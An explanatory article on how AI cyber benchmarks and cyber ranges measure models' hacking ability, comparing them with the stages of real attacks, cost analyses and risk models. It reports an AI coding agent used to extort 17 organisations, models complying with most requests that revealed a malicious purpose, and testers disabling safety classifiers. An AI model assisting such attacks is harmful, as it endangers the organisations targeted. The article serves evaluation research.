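# AI cyber benchmarks and the demands of real attacks: zero-day discovery, target selection, coordination and persistence

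## What a cyberattack requires and how AI cyber skill is tested

AI cyber benchmarks are sets of hacking tasks that developers, government institutes and academics use to measure how well language models can attack computer systems. The models work as agents, using software that lets them run commands, read the results and try again, sometimes for hours, without human input. Decisions about release depend partly on the scores. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI relied partly on three sets of tasks when it judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of that level, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

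A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses one. A known vulnerability is already public and usually has a patch available. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists.

### One intrusion, from choice of victim to theft

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal personal records and demand money for not publishing them. Before hacking anything, it has to choose a victim. It considers which companies hold records they would pay to protect, which have weak security, and which would take more effort than the payment would justify. The group then begins reconnaissance, gathering information about the chosen company's staff, its internet-facing machines and the software on them. Next it needs initial access, a first foothold inside the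 network, which may come from a deceptive email to an employee, a stolen password or a vulnerability in a public web server.

The first machine the group gets into seldom holds the records. The account it controls there may have few permissions, so the group looks for a way to gain more (privilege escalation). It then moves from machine to machine (lateral movement), often using account names and passwords collected along the way, and some of those machines turn out to be of no use. This takes time, during which computers restart and staff change their passwords. MITRE defines persistence as the techniques attackers use to keep their access through such interruptions.

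Throughout the attack, the intruder tries to evade detection by looking like an ordinary user or interfering with the tools that would raise an alarm. The intruder also has to disguise the messages that control the compromised machines. The US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that attackers commonly make them look like normal, expected traffic. At the end, the group collects the records and copies them out of the network, which security staff call exfiltration.

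The stages don't always happen in this order, because an intruder who loses a machine goes back to an earlier one. The pace also varies. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers needed months of effort to exploit a vulnerability at the credit bureau Equifax and extract its data. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's account of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in 2025. The agent worked through nearly the same stages, from scanning remote-access gateways to drafting the ransom notes.

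The standard catalogue of these stages is ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to exercises in which one MITRE team imitated known attackers on a monitored part of MITRE's own network while another team tried to detect them. The catalogue separates tactics, the attacker's goals at a given moment, from techniques, the means of reaching them. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part on company networks now has 227 techniques under 15 tactics, with entries on 178 attacker groups. The April edition of *Updates* (2026) records the split of evasion into two tactics, stealth, which means hiding one's actions, and defence impairment, which means breaking the tools defenders rely on.

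Jackson and colleagues recommend mapping AI tests to ATT&CK so that evaluators can see which parts of an attack they have left out. But ATT&CK documents only behaviour that someone has observed and reported, and Strom and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist. A test that covers more techniques is not necessarily closer to a real attack, because an intruder needs only the few that work. ATT&CK's fifteen tactics also begin with reconnaissance and do not include choosing a victim.

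### Four abilities that hold back skilled attackers

A person can be very good at breaking into a given machine and still fail as an attacker. Attacks also depend on zero-day discovery, target selection, coordination and persistence, and any of these can be the limiting factor.

Zero-day discovery matters most against well-maintained systems. Once a company has installed every patch, exploits for known vulnerabilities stop working, and the attacker must find a new flaw or another way in. The search takes a lot of work, and about as much whether the flaw gives access to ten systems or ten million. Zhuo and colleagues give this as the reason attackers concentrate on widely used software. Many intrusions need no zero-day, because a stolen password works on a fully patched machine.

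Target selection means deciding which organisation, system or person to attack, based on its value, how vulnerable it is and how much work the attack would take. A bad choice can waste weeks of skilled work on a company with nothing worth stealing. Because skilled labour is scarce, attackers have tended either to concentrate it on a few valuable victims or to send the same crude automated attack to thousands.

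Coordination means keeping many steps, tools, agents or people working towards one objective. Errors compound over a long sequence of steps. If any failed step ends the attempt, an attack with 32 steps that each succeed 95% of the time will succeed about one time in five ($0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$). An attacker who notices a failure and recovers from it succeeds far more often, so recovery can matter more than skill at any single step.

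The last of the four is persistence, which means keeping access after restarts, lost credentials or attempts to remove the intruder. If defenders evict an intruder on the third day, the intruder loses the progress made on the first two. Stealth, which means reaching the objective without being noticed or identified, is a separate ability, but an intruder who is noticed will soon face attempts at removal.

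OpenAI drew up a similar list by analyzing past incidents that caused severe harm. It found that every one required skill in finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end towards a goal, and operating consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid detection. The list does not include target selection as a separate skill.

### Four kinds of test

The oldest and simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, which hackers invented as a sport. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes the set-up. The model connects to a vulnerable server where testers have hidden a string of characters, the flag, and solves the task by returning that string. The format is popular largely because a program can grade it by comparing two strings. The result is all or nothing, so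 testers often add checkpoints or read the logs to see how far a failed attempt got. The test ends once the model returns the flag, so it doesn't check whether the model could have carried a large volume of data out of the network, or whether a monitoring system would have caught it. The best models now solve so many of these tasks that the tests no longer separate them well.

Known-vulnerability tasks use real flaws that someone has already found. The model receives a copy of the affected software and an amount of help that varies widely between tests, and it succeeds if its exploit works. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark built on flaws in open-source web applications, requires the model to identify the vulnerability as well as exploit it. In ExploitGym, the model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit, as Siddik (2026) explains in *Cyber-Capable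 AI Agents*. Such help can determine whether the model succeeds. Siddik cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, exploited 87% of a set of critical known vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions and 7% when it did not. Current models are far stronger, so the size of that gap is out of date, but testers still have to state what help they gave. These tasks end once the exploit works, so they don't test what an intruder would do next inside the network.

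Open-ended tests on real software give the model less help. The tester gives the model a whole program, sometimes a very large one, and the model has to find its weaknesses. CyberGym is partly open-ended. Zhuo and colleagues write that the agent gets an entire project with no label on the vulnerable functions and must work out which input reaches and triggers the flaw. In a fully open-ended test, the testers have no particular flaw in mind. The model succeeds if it finds a vulnerability that is real and new, and somebody has to confirm both because there is no answer key. This is the only format that measures zero-day discovery directly. It usually ends with a proof that the flaw exists, which is still some way short of an attack on anyone who runs the software.

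Cyber ranges are simulated networks of several machines. Ghanem stresses that in a typical capture-the-flag task all the machines are visible to each other, whereas a range has firewalls between its parts, so the agent must explore, backtrack and apply what it learned in one place to another. Testers count how many steps of a planned attack the model completes, or check whether it produced the intended effect. The model usually starts inside the network. Asked about this, Ghanem said that there are many ways to get initial access and that AISI wanted to know what an agent does afterwards. The two ranges in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) are also undefended.

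The following comparison shows which parts of an attack each type of test usually covers. "Given" means the testers supply that part at the start, "scored" means it counts towards the result, and "absent" means the test leaves it out. Individual benchmarks sometimes differ from this pattern.

| Stage or ability | Capture-the-flag task | Known-vulnerability task | Open-ended test on real software | Cyber range |
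|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | given | given | given | given |
| Reconnaissance | mostly absent | mostly absent | absent | scored, inside the network only |
| Finding the vulnerability | scored, for a planted flaw | given in part | scored | scored, for planted weaknesses |
| Initial access | scored, on a single server | scored, as a working exploit | absent unless the task requires an exploit | given |
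| Privilege escalation | scored in some tasks | scored in some tasks | mostly absent | scored |
| Movement between machines | mostly absent | absent | absent | scored |
| Persistence | absent | absent | absent | not tested against removal |
| Evasion | absent | absent | absent | absent where the range is undefended |
| Data theft | retrieving the flag stands in for it | mostly absent | absent | scored where theft is the goal |
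| Coordination | scored in small part | scored in small part | mostly absent | scored, for one attack on one network |

Some of the gaps have mundane causes. Ghanem observes that long reconnaissance bores human players, so the designers of these competition puzzles left it out, and the designers of AI tests carried over the omission. Realistic networks are scarce because the engineers who could build them are busy defending real ones. Zhuo and colleagues criticize widely used benchmarks for not testing whether an AI can chain several exploits or control compromised machines remotely. Their survey mainly covers public benchmarks, and a cyber range built by a government institute can fill part of that gap.

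### How the conditions of a test move its score

A solve rate is the share of tasks or attempts that succeed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the model had. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 3 of 10 attempts. That is 30% per attempt, but a tester who counts every range completed at least once would list it as solved. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is about 97% for $p = 0.3$ and $k = 10$. Which figure matters depends on the target. A criminal who attacks thousands of poorly watched companies can tolerate a low success rate, as Zhuo and colleagues argue. Against a company whose staff are watching, an attacker may not get a second attempt after a clumsy first one.

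The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. AISI caps its suite of shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. With the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, which AISI estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours. It also solved the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its ranges and expects performance to keep rising beyond that. According to The Decoder, AISI found that a larger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit, and barely helps where feedback is late or missing. Much of a real intrusion lacks timely feedback, since nobody tells the intruder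 that an alarm has gone off.

The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for acting. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its shorter tasks and says that this and the token cap hold scores down. A team with a better scaffold can get better results from the same model. Siddik concludes that scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable because their task types, scaffolds and definitions of success differ.

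A released model may refuse to hack, and separate programs called classifiers may block requests that look like an attack. Testers often switch these safeguards off. OpenAI says that AISI ran range evaluations of its models with cyber classifiers disabled, to measure underlying capability, and with internet access enabled so that agents could find their own tools. Scores obtained this way measure what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer would get. They are also weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as specifying that testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and had given it network access to do so.

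### Scores as proxies

Testers can't let a model attack a hospital to learn whether it could extort one, so they measure a related skill, or proxy, and infer the answer from that. Meta's safety framework, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, relies on a large inference of this kind. Meta fears the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, and the enabling capability it names is reliable success on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI makes a similar inference when it uses CVE-Bench to test consistency in operations, by which it means both reliability and avoiding discovery. Repeated success against web applications is some evidence of reliability, but not of the ability to avoid discovery.

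Solving expert puzzles is plausibly close to a necessary condition for being able to break into hardened systems without help, but it is not a sufficient one. A model that could break into such systems should also be able to solve the puzzles, so repeated failure is evidence that it can't. Success doesn't show that it can, because the puzzles leave out most of what the table lists. OpenAI writes that such tasks miss "the capabilities that turn point exploits into scalable, resilient cyber operations."

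Failed tests also need careful interpretation. Jackson and colleagues point out that evaluations set only a lower bound on what a model can do. As a small example, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task every time once the cap was removed. A failure is informative when the model had a generous budget, a good scaffold and no active safeguards. Even then, it is evidence only against the tested skill, which an attack may not require. Someone who already has a stolen password doesn't need an exploit on the first day, and a model that fails every exploit task might still help that person sort the stolen files and write the ransom note.

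## Arguments that capability scores are not measures of attack risk

Even a perfect test of hacking skill would not show how many people would use that skill in attacks, how often, or how much damage they would do. Risk analysts usually consider the hazard (the specific way harm could come about), how often it is likely to happen, and its consequences. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) applies this scheme to AI hacking tests. Benchmark designers pick a hazard when they pick a skill to test. The score is some evidence of frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But frequency also depends on whether attackers have reasons to adopt the tool, and the score does not measure consequences.

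### Adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda name four things that would lead attackers to adopt an AI tool. It might make their existing operations cheaper. It might let them attack many victims at once, where human labour used to limit the number. It might need little expertise, which matters most to opportunists with no hacking background. It might get past existing defences at least as often as their present methods do. A solve rate doesn't directly measure any of these. A model that solves a puzzle for $500 usually gets the same mark as one that solves it for $5.

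Three more factors determine how much harm follows. The same tool does more damage if the group using it is capable and wants to cause a lot of harm. A new kind of attack is worse than a faster version of an old one, because nobody has built defences against it. And a tool that lets unskilled people carry out attacks that used to require expertise increases the number of attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023 over 2022, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and researchers had shown that language models write effective phishing emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service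 that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, testing how convincing a model's emails are measures the wrong skill.

These figures are suggestive but not conclusive, because slow adoption would look the same in the first year, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. Jackson and colleagues report later counts from the same working group, which recorded 1,130,393 attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the 274,681 in the same quarter of 2020. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI either, because it starts more than two years before ChatGPT. They also describe an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which an automated system researched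 its targets and wrote to them. The system got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts did and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. Better emails can therefore make a campaign much more effective, even if email quality did not limit the number of campaigns.

Security researchers have misjudged attackers' preferences before. A 2013 paper showed that tiny, carefully computed changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and thousands of papers on such "adversarial examples" followed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using these computed changes to cause harm in a working system; people who wanted to fool a camera did things like wearing a mask.

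To try out their scheme, the two authors tested a use of AI that developers had already reported, in which an attacker asks an ordinary chat assistant technical questions. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased requests, each for one small job drawn from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as debugging a script. They also wrote a version of each that revealed the malicious purpose. A program marked the answers by looking for required text or by running the model's scripts in an isolated environment. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2023 or 2024 and long superseded. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the neutral requests and 64% to 81% of those that revealed the purpose. They answered 55% (Claude), 52% (GPT-4) and 33% (Gemini) of the neutral requests correctly.

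Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although the scores alone might have caused alarm because the models almost never refused and were often right. A chat assistant helped people learn known techniques faster, but it did not greatly reduce costs, multiply the number of victims or enable a complete novice to carry out an attack.

That rating was their own judgement, and nobody measured the adoption and impact factors behind it. The test included no requests about initial access or lateral movement, and it covered only chat assistants. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations in 2025, by contrast, used an agent that could run commands itself. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned that automating the work after a break-in would be more worrying, because it would save labour and let attackers operate at a larger scale. A risk rating therefore applies to a particular way of using a model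 and can go out of date when someone builds a better scaffold.

### Looking for the expensive stages

Cost is the easiest adoption factor to quantify. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind build an evaluation method around it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They propose tracking the price of a basket of typical attacks, and compare this to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

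To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drawing on records from Google's threat intelligence staff. Part of this material covers the use of Google's Gemini by known hacking groups from over 20 countries. They combined it with data on past incidents and chose attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The result was seven types:

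- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which means overwhelming a service until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people open

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. They divided each attack into the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated how much work a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat the attacks without AI. The researchers converted the days of work into money at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total. Weaponization,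 in which attackers build their malicious tools, was a bottleneck in nine cases and accounted for 36% of the cost on average.

This is better evidence about costs than benchmarks provide, but there isn't much of it. All the experts worked for one company, the sample consists of attacks that became famous, and a single case can dominate an average. For example, the final stage, in which attackers steal data or do damage, cost $525,000 on average in the cases where it was a bottleneck, but $16,500 when the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 is excluded.

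Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, on 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs, each aimed at one or more bottlenecks. Some required finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, some required avoiding detection tools, and others took place in simulated networks. The model could issue 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% of those on developing malware, 11% of those on gathering information, and 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models of that time mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

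The framework covers more of an attack than most benchmarks do. Its last step is to score how much a model lowers an attacker's costs, but the numerical results are solve rates. A defender can't work out from a 40% solve rate on evasion challenges how many days of work the model would save an attacker. All 50 tasks also used the capture-the-flag format.

### What cheaper exploits would change

Making one stage of an attack cheaper has a limited effect on the total cost. Suppose a hypothetical attack costs $100,000, with $50,000 spent on developing an exploit and the rest on reconnaissance, servers, moving through the network and collecting the money. If an AI model makes exploit development ten times cheaper, the exploit costs $5,000 and the whole attack costs $55,000. A group with a budget of $1 million could then pay for 18 attacks instead of 10, and for 20 if exploits were free.

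In general, if a stage accounts for a share $s$ of the cost and AI makes it $k$ times cheaper, the new cost as a fraction of the old is

$$(1-s) + \frac{s}{k}.$$

However large $k$ gets, the number of attacks possible on a fixed budget can't grow by more than a factor of $1/(1-s)$. This is the same relation as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI did tasks within its abilities at about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. In the invented example, a thirtyfold saving on exploits would reduce the cost to 52% of the original, barely lower than with a tenfold saving.

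The expert estimates from Google allow a rough version of this calculation for each real stage. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from Rodriguez and colleagues, and the last is $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is their average share for that stage.

| Stage | Cases (of 13) where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Most that a fixed budget could gain if the stage were free |
|---|---|---|---|
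| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | 1.56 times as many attacks |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | 1.24 times |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | 1.21 times |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | 1.11 times |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | 1.09 times |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | 1.07 times |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | 1.03 times |

On these figures, a model that performed weaponization perfectly and for free, but did nothing else, would let attackers with fixed budgets launch about 50% more attacks. That increase would be serious, but much smaller than a headline about automated malware might suggest.

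The calculation assumes, though, that the attacker could already carry out every stage by paying for it, which isn't true of many groups. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each have $110,000 a year to spend, but only 50 of them have anyone who can write an exploit. At the old price, those 50 can afford one attack each, or 50 attacks a year in total. If AI supplies the missing skill and lowers the price to $55,000, all 1,000 groups can afford two attacks each, or 2,000 in total. The number of possible attacks rises fortyfold, although the price of each falls by less than half. These numbers are invented too, and the result is an upper limit, because some groups would lack other skills or would not want to attack. A group that can't break in by itself can also sometimes buy stolen passwords from one that can, so a missing skill may make an attack more expensive rather than impossible.

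The limit also disappears if AI makes every stage cheaper. A tenfold saving on all stages cuts the cost of an attack to 10%, so the same budget buys ten times as many. If a tenth of the original cost is human work that AI can't reduce, the cost falls only to 19% and the budget buys about five times as many. The stages that still need people then affect the number of attacks more than how well the model does the others. It therefore matters a great deal that tests leave out persistence, stealth and coordination. An attacker has to pay people for this work unless the model can do it, in which case most of the limit on the number of attacks is gone.

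Finally, the calculation ignores whether an attack succeeds. If AI cuts the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $55,000 and raises its chance of success from 10% to 20%, the average cost per successful attack falls from $1 million to $275,000. A reliable model could therefore improve an attacker's finances more than the labour savings alone suggest.

### Turning scores into risk estimates

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage, whereas its cost is the sum of the stages' costs. If an attacker gets through all the other stages half the time but produces working malware only 1% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. Raising the 1% to 50% makes success fifty times as likely. A model can therefore have a very large effect by helping with the weakest stage, but almost none by helping with a stage that already works 95% of the time.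 An analyst needs an estimate of the success rate at each stage to tell these cases apart.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It tests a way to estimate risk from benchmark results for one stage of an attack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends tailored phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of developing and deploying the malware without AI at 25%. The researchers then showed security experts five tasks from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's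 chance of success at this stage if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the attack changed, the upper figure would make the whole attack 2.6 times as likely to succeed. The strongest models now solve most puzzles of this kind, so the higher range, if it was right, applies today. The evidence for that range is thin. Seven experts answered all the questions, the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the questions, and opinions diverged widely. The experts had 15 minutes per task, including the discussion.

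A larger project followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year as

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

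They represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The first input is the hardest task that a model can solve on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Each later variable, such as the chance of gaining initial access, has one estimate for a world without AI and others for different levels of AI skill. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

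For AI with the best benchmark results of autumn 2025, the estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to a view that AI tools of that time would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in how they obtained the estimates.

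That flaw arises because most of the numbers came from a language model. The researchers approached 43 security experts and nine agreed to take part, enough to cover one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five simulated experts. Where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and after all the estimates were multiplied together, the human figure for the increase in damage could be more than ten times larger. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from a model that could solve a harder task, although by definition it could also solve all the easier ones. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers about a third of the figure for attackers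 without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The network depends even more on guesswork for abilities that benchmarks miss. In some scenarios, the researchers set the success rate of reconnaissance at 100% and either did the same for evading defences or left it out, assuming that skill at these tasks would raise the odds of success at other steps. They had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they used puzzle and vulnerability scores instead. The risk model also leaves out any new defences that defenders adopt in response to AI-assisted attacks. Experts have to guess how an AI model's ability to solve a difficult cryptography puzzle will affect the number of ransomware attacks next year, and there are no data to check the guess against.

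Jackson and colleagues proposed in January 2026 using Bayesian networks to decide when a model has crossed a risk threshold. The networks would combine benchmark results with testers' attempts to break a model's safeguards, incident reports, and expert opinion weighted by each expert's confidence. In their phishing example, the growth in AI-enabled attacks might depend on how easily attackers can get AI tools and how well filters detect the messages. An analyst could change one input to see how much the result changes, or start from a bad outcome and work back to its most likely causes.

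The paper acknowledges that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that experts disagree about how severe the threats are. The security industry's own reports, a major source of background figures, may exaggerate threats that help sell the industry's products. The network is also hard to check because there is no record of past thresholds crossed to compare it with. The paper suggests giving the network only the information available before a known attack and seeing whether it would have predicted the attack.

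For now, these models are more useful for locating disagreements than for forecasting. If two experts disagree about a final estimate, they can use the model to see whether they differ over the number of attackers or over the chance of getting into a network, and it may be possible to measure at least one of those.

### Trials with human attackers

A human uplift trial would replace some of this guesswork with measurement. Researchers give the same hacking task to comparable people, let some of them use an AI model, and compare the results. These trials can detect help that autonomous tests miss, because a model that can't finish a task alone may still help a person past a step they were stuck on.

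Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention human uplift trials with capture-the-flag challenges among the methods in Meta's CyberSecEval tests, by Bhatt, Wan and colleagues. Those trials date from 2024, so they involved models far weaker than today's. Trials that use puzzles can also show that participants solve puzzles faster, but not whether they could choose a victim or stay hidden for a month. The phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues came closer to real conditions because it counted clicks by people who received the messages, but it covered only the opening stage of an attack.

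Murray and colleagues would prefer to compare attack success with and without AI in controlled studies rather than rely on expert estimates, but they note that such studies are expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, researchers cannot recruit a state's best hackers and have half of them attack espionage targets without AI. Trials can also test only existing models, whereas developers often want to know what the next model will make possible.

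### Scores as an early warning

Defenders of capability tests can accept most of these arguments and still value the scores as an early warning. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so they see a reason to test many of them. An ability that looks harmless today may become useful to attackers once someone builds the right tool around it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider this objection and reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities, which is true but doesn't make the early warning worthless.

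Another argument for the scores is that the same general abilities help at every stage of an attack. A model solving a long puzzle has to plan, write working code, notice errors and change course, as does an intruder in a network. If progress in reasoning and autonomy drives the scores, a sharp rise on puzzles probably comes with some improvement in persistence and coordination, even if nobody has tested them. Murray and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use puzzle scores to make estimates for stages that the puzzles don't contain.

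A single model's skills can be uneven. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection but 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, so someone who saw only the exploitation score would have underestimated its ability to avoid detection. The two sets of challenges may have differed in difficulty, though. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the evasion challenges were easier partly because they required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. Uneven skills within one model are also consistent with the early-warning argument, which says that skills rise together from one model to the next. To test that argument, researchers would have to run many models on many attack stages and see whether improvements on one stage predict improvements on another.

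AISI found that larger token budgets barely help without timely feedback, which is some reason to expect benchmark scores to be more weakly linked to real performance at certain stages of an attack. An agent learns at once whether an exploit has worked, but one trying to stay hidden may get no sign that it has failed until defenders remove it. Gains in solving puzzles might therefore carry over well to privilege escalation and less well to stealth.

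A benchmark used for early warning also has to be able to detect further progress. In the networks built by Murray and colleagues, the benchmark input is the hardest task a model can solve. Two models that can both solve the hardest task on each benchmark therefore get the same risk estimate, even if one is a much more capable attacker.

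## Puzzle challenges and known vulnerabilities

Several widely used hacking tests are nearly unable to detect further progress. One is AISI's suite of shorter tasks, which it calls its narrow suite. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks covering reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, and vulnerability research and exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by a group that tracks AI progress, lists the suite's four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

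In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest tasks on average and Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, Digital Today reported. That gap is too small to rank the two models. The Mythos figure may also be out of date, because AISI later got stronger results from a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. These percentages don't measure speed. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI estimates that a human expert could need about 12 hours.

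By July, AISI was running the suite on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models on these tasks and on its cyber ranges by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The smaller gap matters because a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that people run on their own machines.

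### How the cyber time horizon works

A solve rate depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the suite. AISI therefore also calculates a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated reliability. To get the human times, AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on every task, under the 2.5-million-token cap, and compares the model's success rates with the human times.

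METR, which developed the method for software tasks, assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which $P(t) = 0.8$, or $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. AISI uses the stricter 80% horizon for its headline figures. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

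AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten professional security experts and estimated a broadly similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours.

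Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, but nobody can tell by how much. The suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token cap, and GPT-5.5 came close. Estimating a horizon requires tasks on which the model starts to fail, because they determine where the success curve falls. Without them, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200. If AISI removes the token cap, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon at all. AISI also can't use its cyber ranges to extend the scale, because it has only two, including The Last Ones.

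The human times are uncertain too, especially for the six longest tasks, where AISI has few timed attempts. AISI also warns that models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly but have little trouble with others that people find hard. The reverse-engineering task is an example. A model that finishes a puzzle in ten minutes when people need 12 hours has not worked for 12 hours, so its time horizon is weak evidence that it could keep an intrusion going for that long.

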